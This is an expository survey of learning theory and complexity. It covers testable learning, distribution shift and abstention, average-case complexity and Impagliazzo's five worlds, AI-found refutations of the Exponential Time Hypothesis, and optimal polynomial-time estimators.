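According to *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025), the behaviour of a learner designed for one distribution is "completely undefined" if the data come from another. Even a small departure from the assumed distribution can increase the number of examples needed. In *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) study the easier task of deciding whether any halfspace fits the labels, without finding it. Under the standard Gaussian distribution, this takes about √n labelled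 examples, where n is the number of features. A method that must work for every Gaussian whose variance in each direction is between 1 and 1.01 needs at least about n^(2/3). With a million features, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 examples instead of 1,000. Chen and colleagues had expected methods designed for the standard Gaussian to work reasonably well for Gaussians close to it.

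### Checking the assumption first

A user of the fast learner cannot first confirm that the data are Gaussian, because no finite number of samples is enough. Confirming that strings of n bits are uniformly distributed takes about 2^(n/2) samples, or about 10^15 when n is 100.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's remedy, now called testable learning, is to check only what the learner relies on. It pairs the learner with a tester that accepts or rejects the data. The pair has to meet two conditions:

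- **Composability:** whatever the distribution, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner returns a rule whose error is more than ε above the best in H.
- **Completeness:** if the data follow the assumed distribution, the tester probably accepts.

The tester may accept data that are far from Gaussian, as long as the learner does well on them. For halfspaces, the tester compares the data's low-degree moments, which are averages of products of a few features, with their values under the Gaussian distribution. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that if the moments match closely enough, low-degree polynomials still approximate halfspaces well.

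Such a check can be weaker than a full one and still be useful. In a three-bit example, two fair coin tosses set the first two bits, and the third is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the three bits behave like independent fair coin tosses, so the data pass a check of single bits and pairs. They fail a check of triples because the three bits are never all 1. A learner whose proof uses only single bits and pairs can still safely use these data. For 100 bits, checking every product of up to four bits means estimating about 4.1 million averages, which is far more practical than collecting 10^15 samples.

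The first such tester-learner pair for halfspaces took time n^Õ(1/ε⁴). Follow-up work soon cut this to n^Õ(1/ε²), the same as for the best learner without a tester, so the check adds little to the running time. Other assumptions take much longer to check. A rule on n bits is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never turns a yes into a no. Under the uniform distribution, learning such rules takes time 2^Õ(√n/ε²), but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester-learner pair needs 2^Ω(n). Going from 100 bits to 400 doubles the first exponent and quadruples the second, so anyone who assumes the uniform distribution here needs evidence for it other than a test of the data.

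None of this is necessary if some rule in H is always right and labelled examples are plentiful, because the user can test the learner's rule on fresh examples. In the agnostic case, such a test may not show whether the learner succeeded, because an error of 30% could mean either that the learner failed or that no rule in H does better.

Bun and colleagues study how to check the assumed distribution, separately from the learner. They fix a class of yes-or-no tests and ask whether any of them returns yes noticeably more or less often on the data than under the assumed distribution. In their example, the data are the features of patients with a disease, and the tests are simple decision trees that might pick out an overrepresented group. If the class of tests has VC dimension d, about d/ε² samples are enough to detect any difference larger than ε. The number of samples stays polynomial even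 if the class contains every test computable within a fixed polynomial time limit, though the computation may be too slow.

The same idea works for tasks other than learning. Chen and colleagues let their halfspace tester answer "accept", "reject" or "tantrum". "Tantrum" means that the inputs do not fit the assumed distribution, and the tester must not give this answer when they do. If it accepts or rejects, the answer is probably right whatever the distribution. Their tester can query the label of any point and needs about n^(2/3) queries, while one that must always accept or reject needs roughly n. A companion paper, *Testable Testing* (2026), defines testers of this kind for properties in general. *Relatively Smart* (2026) does not assume a single distribution and uses certifiable guarantees as a benchmark for each distribution separately.

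### Checking for a shift

Testable learning still assumes that training and test inputs have the same source. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, remove this assumption. Their learner gets labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the distribution it will face in use. It either returns a rule or refuses, and must meet two conditions with high probability:

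- **Soundness:** if it returns a rule, the rule's error on the test distribution is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the two distributions of inputs are the same, it returns a rule.

The test distribution can be anything, but the efficient algorithms need a training distribution of a known type, such as Gaussian or uniform. Soundness in this form also assumes that the same rule in H gives the right answers on both distributions. Otherwise the guarantee weakens to an error of ε plus a term proportional to λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on λ.

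One of their methods compares moments, as in testable learning. Another works for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. In two dimensions this boundary is a line, and the training examples narrow down its angle. If one degree of uncertainty remains, the possible lines sweep out two thin wedges, and outside the wedges they all classify inputs the same way. About 0.6% of Gaussian inputs fall inside the wedges. The learner counts the test inputs that do and refuses if there are too many. A small shift in the input distribution can therefore lead to a refusal if it moves inputs into the wedges, while even a large shift does no harm if it avoids them.

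The completeness condition is weak because it lets a learner refuse after any change in distribution, however harmless. An evaluator who wants fewer refusals can ask for a tolerant learner, which must also return a rule when the two distributions are close. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that tolerant learning is possible under conditions previously known to be enough only for the basic version.

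Researchers have also extended the range of problems and improved the guarantee. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this kind for broad classes of problems where the answer is a number rather than yes or no, including learning some neural networks. When the training distribution is bounded, their running times match the best known for learning without a shift.

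In November 2026, Stavropoulos replaced the usual training goal with finding a rule h that, on the test inputs, disagrees with each rule f in H no more often than f is wrong in training, up to a small margin. Checking this requires no test labels, and a rule that passes has a test error of at most λ + ε. The usual guarantee adds to this bound the lowest training error of any rule in H. If the best rule has 5% error and nothing has shifted, λ is 10%. The usual guarantee is then 15% + ε and the new one is 10% + ε, while a learner that can rely on there being no shift is guaranteed 5% + ε.

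### Declining to answer

A learner that can only accept or refuse the whole test set may throw away many easy inputs because of a few strange ones. Goldwasser and colleagues instead let it abstain on individual inputs. It returns a rule and a set of inputs on which to use it. The model, called PQ learning, limits two quantities for any training distribution P and any test distribution Q:

- the probability that an input from Q is one the learner answers and gets wrong
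- the probability that the learner abstains on an input from P

Abstaining is essential, because if every training example were the same, the learner would have no information about any other input. The learner also needs access to the unlabelled test inputs. Otherwise, an opponent who found one input that the learner gets wrong could fill the test set with copies of it.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a rule h in the ordinary way. It then looks for another rule in H that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining test inputs. When the search fails, h can't be wrong on many of the inputs that are left. If it were, the search would have found the true rule, which is in H and agrees with h on the training examples. Each round removes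 at least a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from P.

With n labelled training examples, n unlabelled test inputs and VC dimension d, the limits on errors and abstentions are both roughly √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. For intervals on a line, with n = 100,000 and a 1% chance of failure, the exact limits are about 9% for errors and 4.5% for abstentions. Halving the limits takes about four times as many examples, compared with twice as many without a shift, where the rate is d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on √(d/n) in general.

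A standard that uses these limits should account for how they count errors and abstentions. The error rate is a share of all test inputs, including those the learner abstains on. If a learner answers only 10% of them and the error limit is 5%, half of its answers could be wrong. The abstention limit covers only inputs from P. Under Q the learner may abstain more often, by up to the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 100% if the two have no inputs in common.

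A system can also abstain more often for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning for problems like gender classification from photographs, where commercial systems have been highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data consisted mostly of light-skinned ones. A system that abstained on dark-skinned faces would make fewer mistakes, but it would still serve those people badly. They recommend collecting more diverse examples, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

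Imperfect labels weaken the guarantee considerably. If the rule that does best across training and test inputs is wrong on 1% of each, the total of errors and abstentions can't in general go below about 10%, ignoring constants, because the limit depends on the square root of that error rate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the sharpest known trade-off between errors and abstentions. Suppose also that no rule has less than 1% error in training. If the learner may abstain on 10% of training inputs, their bound on errors is 1% + (1% + 1%)/0.10, or 21%, plus ε. Allowing 20% abstentions reduces it to 11% plus ε.

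Their algorithm is also much faster for DNF formulas, lists of alternative conditions such as "A and B, or C and not D". For a formula with s alternatives on d uniformly random bits, the best earlier running time for PQ learning was d^Õ(√s), and theirs is d^O(log² s). If s goes from a thousand to a million, √s grows about 32-fold and log² s grows fourfold. The new running time nearly matches what is known for ordinary PAC learning under the uniform distribution.

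Without an assumption about the training distribution, abstaining on single inputs is no harder than refusing whole test sets. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show how to convert any learner that refuses whole sets into one that abstains input by input. A refusal is evidence that the training and test inputs differ, and their method uses repeated refusals to divide the inputs into regions. It abstains in regions where nearly all the inputs come from the test distribution. Researchers already had evidence that PQ learning, in which the learner abstains input by input, is intractable for halfspaces on arbitrary distributions, so there is now evidence that refusing whole sets is intractable there too. The difficulty disappears if the learner can ask for the right answer to inputs of its own choosing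 before it sees the test set. Someone who can pay an expert to label such inputs may therefore not need to assume anything about either distribution.

Abstaining is more complicated for a system that takes a series of actions, since one bad action can lead to situations it has never seen. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that imitates an expert. It sees the expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but only the situations in the test environment. The learner takes the policies that fit the training data and picks one to follow and a small group to act as validators. It stops as soon as a validator would act differently. With high probability, the learner rarely stops in the training environment, and its expected cost before stopping in the test environment is close to the expert's. If costs are sparse and the policy is the same at every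 step, the amount of data needed doesn't grow with the number of steps.

This guarantee includes only the loss up to the point where the learner stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, trained on dry roads, that pulls over in a blizzard. If stopping is dangerous, as it might be in the middle lane of a motorway, whoever sets the standard has to include that danger in the loss.

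## Allowing every distribution that an efficient process can produce

Covering every distribution can make a problem intractable, as it does for halfspaces, while choosing a single distribution requires defending that choice. Average-case complexity takes a middle course by counting a problem as easy if, for every samplable distribution (one that an efficient process can produce), some efficient algorithm does well on inputs drawn from it. The argument for this standard is that some process with limited computing power produced whatever inputs we meet, so nobody has to identify the process.

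### What "fast on average" means

The obvious definition is that an algorithm is fast on average if its expected running time is polynomial. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain why this doesn't work. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on most inputs of length n and 2^n steps on a fraction 2^(−n) of them. Its expected running time is

n × (1 − 2^(−n)) + 2^n × 2^(−n), or about n + 1

On a simpler kind of computer that needs t² steps to imitate t steps, the same algorithm takes 2^(2n) steps on the rare inputs, so its average is at least 2^(2n) × 2^(−n) = 2^n. For n = 100, the average rises from about 101 steps to more than 10^30, although the slow inputs are just as rare as before. Worst-case definitions don't have this problem, because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. The median running time doesn't have it either, but an algorithm can have a low median and still be exponentially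 slow on 30% of inputs.

Leonid Levin's repair, published in 1986, limits how often long runs may happen. In an equivalent form, an algorithm runs in polynomial time on average if there are a polynomial p and a constant c > 0 such that, for every T,

probability that the running time exceeds T ≤ p(n)/T^c

The algorithm in the example meets this condition with c = 1, and still meets it with c = 1/2 after the move to the simpler computer. In general, t² exceeds T exactly when t exceeds √T, so squaring the running time halves c but leaves it positive. The 70/30 algorithm fails for every c because it has a 30% chance of taking exponential time, while the permitted chance of taking that long shrinks towards zero as n grows.

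The size of c matters in practice. Finishing on all but a fraction δ of inputs may take up to (p(n)/δ)^(1/c) steps. If p(n) = n, n = 100 and c = 1, finishing on 99% of inputs takes at most 10,000 steps, and finishing on 99.9% takes at most 100,000. With c = 1/2, the limits are 100 million and 10 billion steps. A vendor who promises "polynomial time on average" should therefore be able to state c.

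### Wrong answers and "don't know"

Adding a time limit makes such an algorithm always finish. It runs for at most (p(n)/δ)^(1/c) steps and outputs "don't know" if it has no answer by then. It is never wrong, and it outputs "don't know" on at most a fraction δ of inputs.

The conversion also works in reverse. A user can run an algorithm of this kind with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, until it answers. Each round takes longer than the last by a constant factor, but the chance of needing another round halves, and Levin's definition allows this tradeoff.

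A weaker standard lets the algorithm give wrong answers on a fraction δ of inputs without warning. If only 1% of inputs have the answer yes, a program that always outputs no passes this standard with δ = 1%. It fails the stricter one because it has no way to identify which answers to replace with "don't know". For an NP problem, a user can check a yes if it comes with a solution, but usually can't check a no, so most undetected errors are cases where the program missed a solution.

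In 1995 Impagliazzo didn't know whether the two standards agree on whether all of NP is easy on average, and Goldberg and colleagues still handle them separately in 2026. The exact failure rate makes less difference to whether hard problems exist. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a theorem of Ryan O'Donnell's under which failure rates from 1/p(n), for a polynomial p, up to 1/2 − 1/n^0.33 are essentially equivalent. If there is an NP problem on which every efficient algorithm fails at the low rate, then there is an NP problem on which every efficient algorithm fails at the high rate. For n = 1,000 the high rate is about 40%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

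### Why every samplable distribution

Allowing every possible distribution turns an average-case standard back into a worst-case one. Levin proved that there is a single distribution on which an NP problem is easy on average only if it is easy on every input. The universal distribution, which gives higher probability to inputs that short programs can print, has this property, but no efficient program can sample from it.

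Levin's original theory covered a narrower class, in which an efficient program can calculate how probable each input is. This leaves out some ordinary sources. For example, a program can easily pick two large random primes and multiply them, but calculating the probability of a given product seems to require finding out whether it has two such factors. The class of samplable distributions includes this source because it only requires a program that generates the inputs.

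Bogdanov and Trevisan say one can argue that any distribution that occurs "in nature" should be samplable. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, base this argument on the strong Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an efficient randomised program can imitate any physical process. If the thesis is true, some such program could have generated a hospital's scans or a shop's orders, even if nobody ever writes it. Impagliazzo more informally presumes that real life would not "solve intractable problems just to give us a hard time." Quantum computers may be an exception to the thesis, able to produce distributions that no efficient ordinary program can.

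The standard allows a different algorithm for each distribution, but for problems with checkable solutions, users can benefit without knowing their distribution. Levin, in *Hardness of Search Problems*, recalls finding an algorithm that is the fastest possible for any such problem, up to a constant factor. It runs all programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and returns the first output that passes the check. If a good algorithm exists for the user's distribution, this one is slower by at most a constant factor. But that factor roughly doubles with each bit of the good algorithm's program, so a 100-bit program could already mean a slowdown by a factor of about 10^30.

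### One distribution that stands in for the rest

There are too many samplable distributions to check one by one, but Levin found a problem, bounded halting, for which one distribution can represent many others. The input is a program M that may make guesses, a string x and a time limit t, and the question is whether some sequence of guesses leads M to accept x within t steps. Levin proved that if this problem is easy on average for uniformly random inputs, then every NP problem is easy on average under every distribution whose probabilities an efficient program can calculate.

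The proof uses data compression. An input with probability 2^(−k) gets a code of about k bits, so one with probability 1/1,024 gets about 10 bits. A uniformly random 10-bit string matches that code with probability 1/1,024, so the code turns up about as often as the original input does. To solve a problem on input x, the user compresses x and asks whether a program will accept when it decompresses the code, guesses a solution and checks that solution.

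The match only has to hold up to a polynomial factor. If the factor is 1,000 and the solver for bounded halting fails on one random input in 100,000, it fails on at most 1% of the user's inputs.

This method fails for some samplable distributions. A pseudorandom generator, for example, expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random, and compressing the string would mean recovering the seed. Using the sampler's random bits as the new input, and asking about the problem they produce, avoids compression and makes the input uniformly random, but the bits may also reveal the answer. If the sampler multiplies two random primes, anyone who sees its random bits also sees the factors.

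Impagliazzo and Levin overcame the difficulty in 1990. In their simpler proof, the reduction attaches fresh random bits to each code, so that the results are almost uniformly distributed and rarely coincide, and it guesses the extra information about x that this encoding needs. Their theorem covers every samplable distribution. If an NP problem is hard on average under some samplable distribution, then bounded halting is hard on average under the uniform distribution.

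This makes the choice of distribution less arbitrary. Two people may disagree about whether a scheduling program's inputs resemble a factory's or an airline's, but if random inputs to bounded halting are easy, both sources are easy too, provided they are samplable. So the uniform distribution has a justification here that doesn't depend on its simplicity, because no samplable source of NP problems is harder by more than a polynomial factor.

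But the theorem doesn't cover uniformly random inputs to other problems. Levin notes that researchers have found algorithms that are fast on average for a great many NP-complete problems. Random schedules might be easy even if an airline's are hard, so a vendor can't cite this theorem to justify testing only on random schedules. Bogdanov and Trevisan call bounded halting "somewhat artificial", and in 2008 they considered applying the theory to natural problems an outstanding open question.

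### Professor Grouse and the five worlds

Professor Grouse can humiliate Gauss only if he can show the class the right answer afterwards. Impagliazzo concludes that this restricts Grouse to problems whose solutions are easy to check, which means problems in NP. Grouse's chances depend on which of five possible worlds he lives in. Some of these worlds contain one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs.

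| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Nothing, since Gauss can solve whatever Grouse can check |
| Heuristica | Some inputs are hard, but every samplable distribution is easy on average | Defeat Gauss only after a much longer search |
| Pessiland | Some samplable distribution is hard, but there are no one-way functions | Pose problems that neither of them can solve |
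| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Pose hard problems and know the answers |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Agree on an answer with another pupil while Gauss listens and learns nothing |

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira wrote in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (October 2026) that we do not yet know which of these worlds we live in.

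Heuristica is the most important world for anyone who relies on samplability. Hard inputs exist there, but finding one takes as long as solving it, up to a polynomial. In Impagliazzo's example, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss can't solve in a month. Levin remarks of such a situation that the instances "we could ever find might all be easy."

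Impagliazzo gives two reasons to doubt that life in Heuristica would be as good as in Algorithmica. One is that in Heuristica, unlike in Algorithmica, the time needed to solve a problem depends on how long it took to think of it. Suppose a researcher spends one minute thinking of a problem and two minutes solving it, and the solution suggests a second problem. Finding the second problem took three minutes, so solving it may take six. If this pattern continues, the tenth problem takes 39,366 minutes, or about 27 days, to solve.

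The other reason is that when a problem is solved in stages, an average-case guarantee for one stage can fail if another stage chooses its inputs. A chip designer who wants the smallest circuit for a task could first write a program that checks whether a circuit does the task, and then use it to search for a small one. In Heuristica, the checking program works on most circuits. But the smallest circuits may be very unusual, and the program may fail on them.

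For cryptography, Heuristica is nearly as bad as Algorithmica. Honest users would need about as long to create a secret problem as an eavesdropper needs to solve it, and eavesdroppers are usually willing to spend much more time. Pessiland is no better for honest users, because they can't prove who they are with a problem whose answer nobody knows. One compensation in Pessiland is that, without one-way functions, a program could learn to imitate an unknown algorithm from its inputs and outputs, as long as the inputs came from a samplable distribution.

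### From easy on average to easy always

Ruling out Heuristica would mean proving that if NP is easy on average, it is also easy in the worst case. A necessary step is to prove the same for the polynomial hierarchy. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether a solution exists, and problems higher in the hierarchy alternate "there is" with "for every". One example is the chip designer's problem of deciding whether there is a smaller circuit that gives the right output for every input.

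The main progress so far is Hirahara's theorem, which gives a worst-case time of 2^O(n/log n). Its method measures how hard each input x is. Let k be the length of the shortest program that prints x, however long it runs, and s the length of the shortest program that prints x quickly. Goldberg and colleagues outline how average-case ease leads to an algorithm that solves x in time about 2^(s − k), up to polynomial factors. In the exact version, the quick program may also look up answers to problems in the hierarchy.

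For most inputs, s and k are nearly equal. Any string of n bits has a quick program of about n bits that contains the string and prints it. Short programs are so few that at most one string in 1,024 has a program 10 bits shorter, and at most one in a million has one 20 bits shorter. The factor 2^(s − k) therefore exceeds about 1,000 on at most one input in 1,000, and about a million on at most one in a million, as Levin's definition requires. Any remaining hard inputs have short descriptions that take a long time to expand into the full input. This fits Grouse's experience in Heuristica, where finding a hard problem takes a long computation.

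The worst-case bound comes from adjusting what counts as "quickly". Take an input of a million bits and a limit of a million steps, and square the limit 11 times, which brings it to about 2^41,000. Raising the limit can shorten the shortest program that meets it but never lengthen it. The total reduction is at most about a million bits, so at least one of the 11 squarings reduces the length by at most about 91,000 bits. Ignoring constants, an algorithm that uses this squaring takes about 2^91,000 steps, whereas trying every string of a million bits takes 2^1,000,000. For general n, about log n squarings fit, which gives the exponent n/log n.

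Raising the limit more slowly would give a much better result. If each stage added a million steps to the limit instead of squaring it, a million stages would fit into about 10^12 steps, and in at least one stage the program would shrink by at most about one bit.

Goldberg and colleagues' equivalence theorem is about this difference. The task is to tell apart two kinds of string. Strings of the first kind have a program of at most s bits that prints them within t steps. Strings of the second kind have no such program, even if it is allowed to be slightly longer and given a longer time limit. In the "standard gap" version, the longer limit is a polynomial in t, such as t². In the "mild gap" version, it is t plus a polynomial in n, such as n². With n = 1,000 and t = one billion, t² is 10^18, while t + n² is only 1.001 billion.

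They prove that the hierarchy is easy on average exactly when the standard version is easy, and easy in the worst case exactly when the mild version is. Both versions let the programs use answers to problems in the hierarchy. Ruling out Heuristica for the hierarchy therefore means proving that an efficient algorithm for the standard version would yield one for the mild version. Goldberg and colleagues also prove that, on average, even the version with no time gap is easy if the standard one is.

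The result rules out standard proof techniques that relativise, meaning that they still work when all programs can get immediate answers from the same extra source, called an oracle. With one particular oracle, the standard version is easy and the mild version is hard. This relies on an oracle that Impagliazzo constructed in 2011, with which the hierarchy is easy on average but hard in the worst case.

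Bogdanov and Trevisan had earlier found a limit on another approach, which would solve NP problems in the worst case by sending questions to an average-case solver without examining how the solver works. A method of this kind that fixes all its questions in advance can't succeed unless the hierarchy collapses to a few levels, which most researchers consider unlikely. Neither result shows that Heuristica is possible, because other kinds of proof remain. Hirahara, for instance, has used a proof that doesn't relativise to show that a related problem about learning programs is NP-hard.

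### What the AI proofs of 2026 change

AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but not the question of the gap between average and worst case in NP. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's selection of OpenAI's results as of October 7, lists 40 groups of papers on theoretical computer science, and none of the titles concerns that gap. Fortnow wrote on December 3, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that he does not expect to live to see P versus NP settled "by man or machine".

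Fortnow adds that either answer to the P versus NP question might matter less than people expect. P could equal NP but the algorithm could be too slow to use, or P and NP could differ while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis looks more relevant at first. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cN) steps in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of N true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the hypothesis in October. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both companies released versions of their proofs for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI's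 algorithm takes time 2^O(N log log N/√log N), apart from a polynomial factor, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. In late November, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, pointed to a self-contained 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

None of this weakens Hirahara's theorem. By its contrapositive, if some problem in the hierarchy needs more than 2^O(n/log n) time in the worst case on inputs of n bits, then some problem in the hierarchy is hard on average. 3-SAT could not have been the problem that needs so much time, even if the hypothesis had been true. Each variable needs its own name, so a formula with N different variables takes at least about N log N bits to write down. A formula of n bits therefore has at most about n/log n variables, and trying every setting of them takes 2^O(n/log n) steps.

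The new algorithm also doesn't extend to all of NP. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Nor does it speed up any real calculation. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes anything that fits in a computer's memory. But researchers had relied on the hypothesis since 1999 to argue that various problems have no faster algorithms, and anyone who used it to excuse a slow reasoner now needs a different argument.

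### When the source has more computing power than the reasoner

The case for samplable distributions is strongest when the source of the inputs has no more computing power than the reasoner. That condition fails when an exam board spends six months writing questions for a three-hour paper, or when a company uses a data centre to write test questions for a program on a phone.

A powerful source can raise a reasoner's failure rate by blind search alone. Suppose a reasoner says "don't know" on 1% of inputs from some distribution. A sampler with 100 times its computing power can draw 100 inputs, run the reasoner on each, and submit one that gets a "don't know". It succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^100, so the reasoner's failure rate rises from 1% to about 63%. With m attempts, the sampler can make any input at most m times as likely as before, so the earlier bound for distribution shift applies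 with Λ = m. The reasoner can respond by working longer on each question, which makes failures rarer and means each of the sampler's attempts takes more computation.

A sampler that knows the reasoner's program can tailor its inputs to that program. Goldberg and colleagues cite a theorem of Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma that if NP has no efficient randomised algorithms for the worst case, then every efficient algorithm has some samplable distribution on which it often errs.

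The sampler can find a problem that defeats the reasoner by making the reasoner look for its own mistakes. It gives the reasoner the question "Is there a solvable problem of length n that this reasoner fails to solve?" This is an NP question, because anyone can check a proposed example by looking at its solution and running the reasoner. Suppose such a problem exists. If the reasoner finds an example, the sampler can use that. If it doesn't, it has failed on the question itself, which the sampler can use instead. The question is longer than n, so running the reasoner on it takes the sampler more time than the reasoner would spend on a problem of length n.

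It therefore matters whether the distribution or the algorithm is chosen first. In Heuristica, every samplable distribution chosen in advance has an efficient algorithm that does well on it. But once the algorithm is fixed, someone can build a samplable distribution on which it does badly. A company that publishes a reasoner and then lets others choose the inputs can't rely on a limit to samplable distributions to protect it.

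The extra power needed can be modest. Blanc and colleagues study PAC learning when a circuit of limited size generates the examples. They consider a huge set of inputs whose right answers can be anything, and the answer to every input outside the set is no. They choose the set so that a small circuit can't spread its examples across it. Such a circuit can at most store some members of the set and repeat them, so a learner succeeds by memorising the answers it sees.

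In one of their constructions, the number of examples needed rises gradually with the size of the circuit. In another, a polynomial number is enough for circuits of size s, but circuits of size about s × n × log s require exponentially many. For 100-bit inputs and s = 10,000, ignoring constants, the larger circuits are about 1,300 times the size of the smaller ones. A standard that only requires the source to be "efficient" does not distinguish these cases, so it should also state how much computing power the source may have.

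Requiring samplability also places no limit on which questions a finite test can contain. Someone could spend a year finding 500 questions that a particular reasoner gets wrong and store them in a file. A trivial program can then pick one at random, so the distribution is samplable even though finding the questions took a year. A reasoner that is allowed to learn could memorise the 500 answers, but this might not help with any other question. Anyone judging such a test should therefore check whether the questions came from a process that was already running or were kept because the reasoner got them wrong.

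## Setting a standard for guesses about unfinished calculations

A reasoner that runs out of time on a question can give a probability instead of a guess or "don't know". An engineer might want the probability that a long calculation will overflow, or that a neural network will fail on inputs nobody has time to run. These estimates can't be judged one at a time, because an estimate of 30% may have been reasonable even if the claim turns out to be true. One solution is to choose an input distribution and require the most accurate estimates that an efficient program can make on it. Logical induction and the theory of bounded inductive rationality don't use an input distribution, but their guarantees apply only in the long run.

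### A bet on a number plate

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) opens with an example in which a car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. There is no time to search for factors, but about one in 16 numbers of that size is prime. This one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to about 24% (22% with Kosoy and Appel's rounder figures). A bet on "prime" at those odds breaks even if the chance is one in 11, or about 9%, so it looks like a good bet, although it loses because 7614829 is 271 × 28099.

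Ordinary probability theory does not allow an estimate of 24% here. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that the theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every true statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which is possible only for someone who has already done the calculation.

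The estimate for the number plate also depends on how long the reasoner has. Ruling out 7, 11 and 13 raises it to about 33%. Someone who had ruled out every prime below 271 would put it at just over 60%, and dividing by 271 would then take it to zero. The estimate depends on the source of the number too. If the friend had copied it from a list of products of two primes, the right estimate would be zero before any arithmetic.

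### The most accurate estimate that time allows

Kosoy and Appel define a problem as a function f, which gives the right answer f(x) to each question x, and an input distribution D. For a yes-or-no question, f(x) is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An estimator P is an efficient program that outputs a number P(x), and its loss on x is the squared error, (P(x) − f(x))².

The estimator is optimal if no efficient program can lower the expected squared error by more than a small margin, which shrinks towards zero as the questions get longer. Average-case complexity requires exact answers to most questions, but an optimal estimator may give uncertain estimates for all of them.

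Squared error rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a reasoner can't tell certain questions apart, and a fraction p of them have the answer yes. If it reports r for all of them, its expected squared error is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when r = p. The remaining p(1 − p) is the cost of not being able to tell the questions apart.

The errors of an optimal estimator have no pattern that an efficient program could find. Let S be an efficient test that looks at a question and the estimate, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Let c be the average of (f − P) × S, which measures how well S predicts whether the estimate is too low or too high. Changing the estimate from P to P + cS changes the expected squared error by

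−2c² + c² × (average of S²), which is at most −c²

A test with c = 0.1 would therefore reduce the error by at least 0.01. If P's error is within ε of the lowest possible, no efficient test can have a c above √ε. Conversely, if no efficient test can predict the estimator's errors, the estimator is optimal. Kosoy and Appel prove both directions under some technical conditions, and compare the test to an adversary who tries to exploit the estimator.

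This condition also makes the estimates almost unique. If P and Q both satisfy it, then P − Q is an efficient test, so the averages of (P − f) × (P − Q) and (Q − f) × (P − Q) are both close to zero. Subtracting the second from the first gives the average of (P − Q)², which is therefore also close to zero. Two people who agree on the distribution will therefore get nearly the same estimates for most questions. They may still disagree about any question that rarely comes up, and if the questions are 1,000-bit strings, every string may be that rare.

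Calibration is another way in which optimal estimates behave like probabilities. Among questions with estimates between 70% and 80%, about 70% to 80% have true answers. The permitted deviation is about √(ε/α), where α is the group's share of the distribution. If ε is 0.0001, that is 1.4 percentage points for a group that makes up half of the questions, and 10 points for one that makes up 1%.

The estimator also stays optimal under some changes to the distribution, though with a larger margin. This holds when an efficient program can calculate how much more or less weight each question should get. For example, a user who only cares about an easily recognised 1% of the questions can keep the same estimator, but the margin is 100 times larger.

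### When an optimal estimator exists

Kosoy and Appel prove that every problem has an optimal estimator if the estimator may use a short hint, prepared in advance for each size of question. The hint in their proof is the most accurate program of a limited length. Finding it could take an enormous amount of time, and for some problems no algorithm can find it.

Another of their theorems, which is more practical, covers problems where an efficient program can generate questions together with their answers, for example by starting from the answer and working backwards. The estimator uses this program to make a set of practice questions. It tries every short program on them, picks the one with the lowest squared error, and runs it on the real question. With a limit of a million steps per run, it would try about a million programs of up to 19 bits on 722 practice questions. Few useful programs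 are that short, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

Without hints, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer, so a one-bit hint could store it. Kosoy and Appel show that an estimator that is optimal among programs without hints must also match programs whose hints have a fixed maximum length. The estimator would therefore have to be almost perfect, which is impossible if the answers are too hard to compute.

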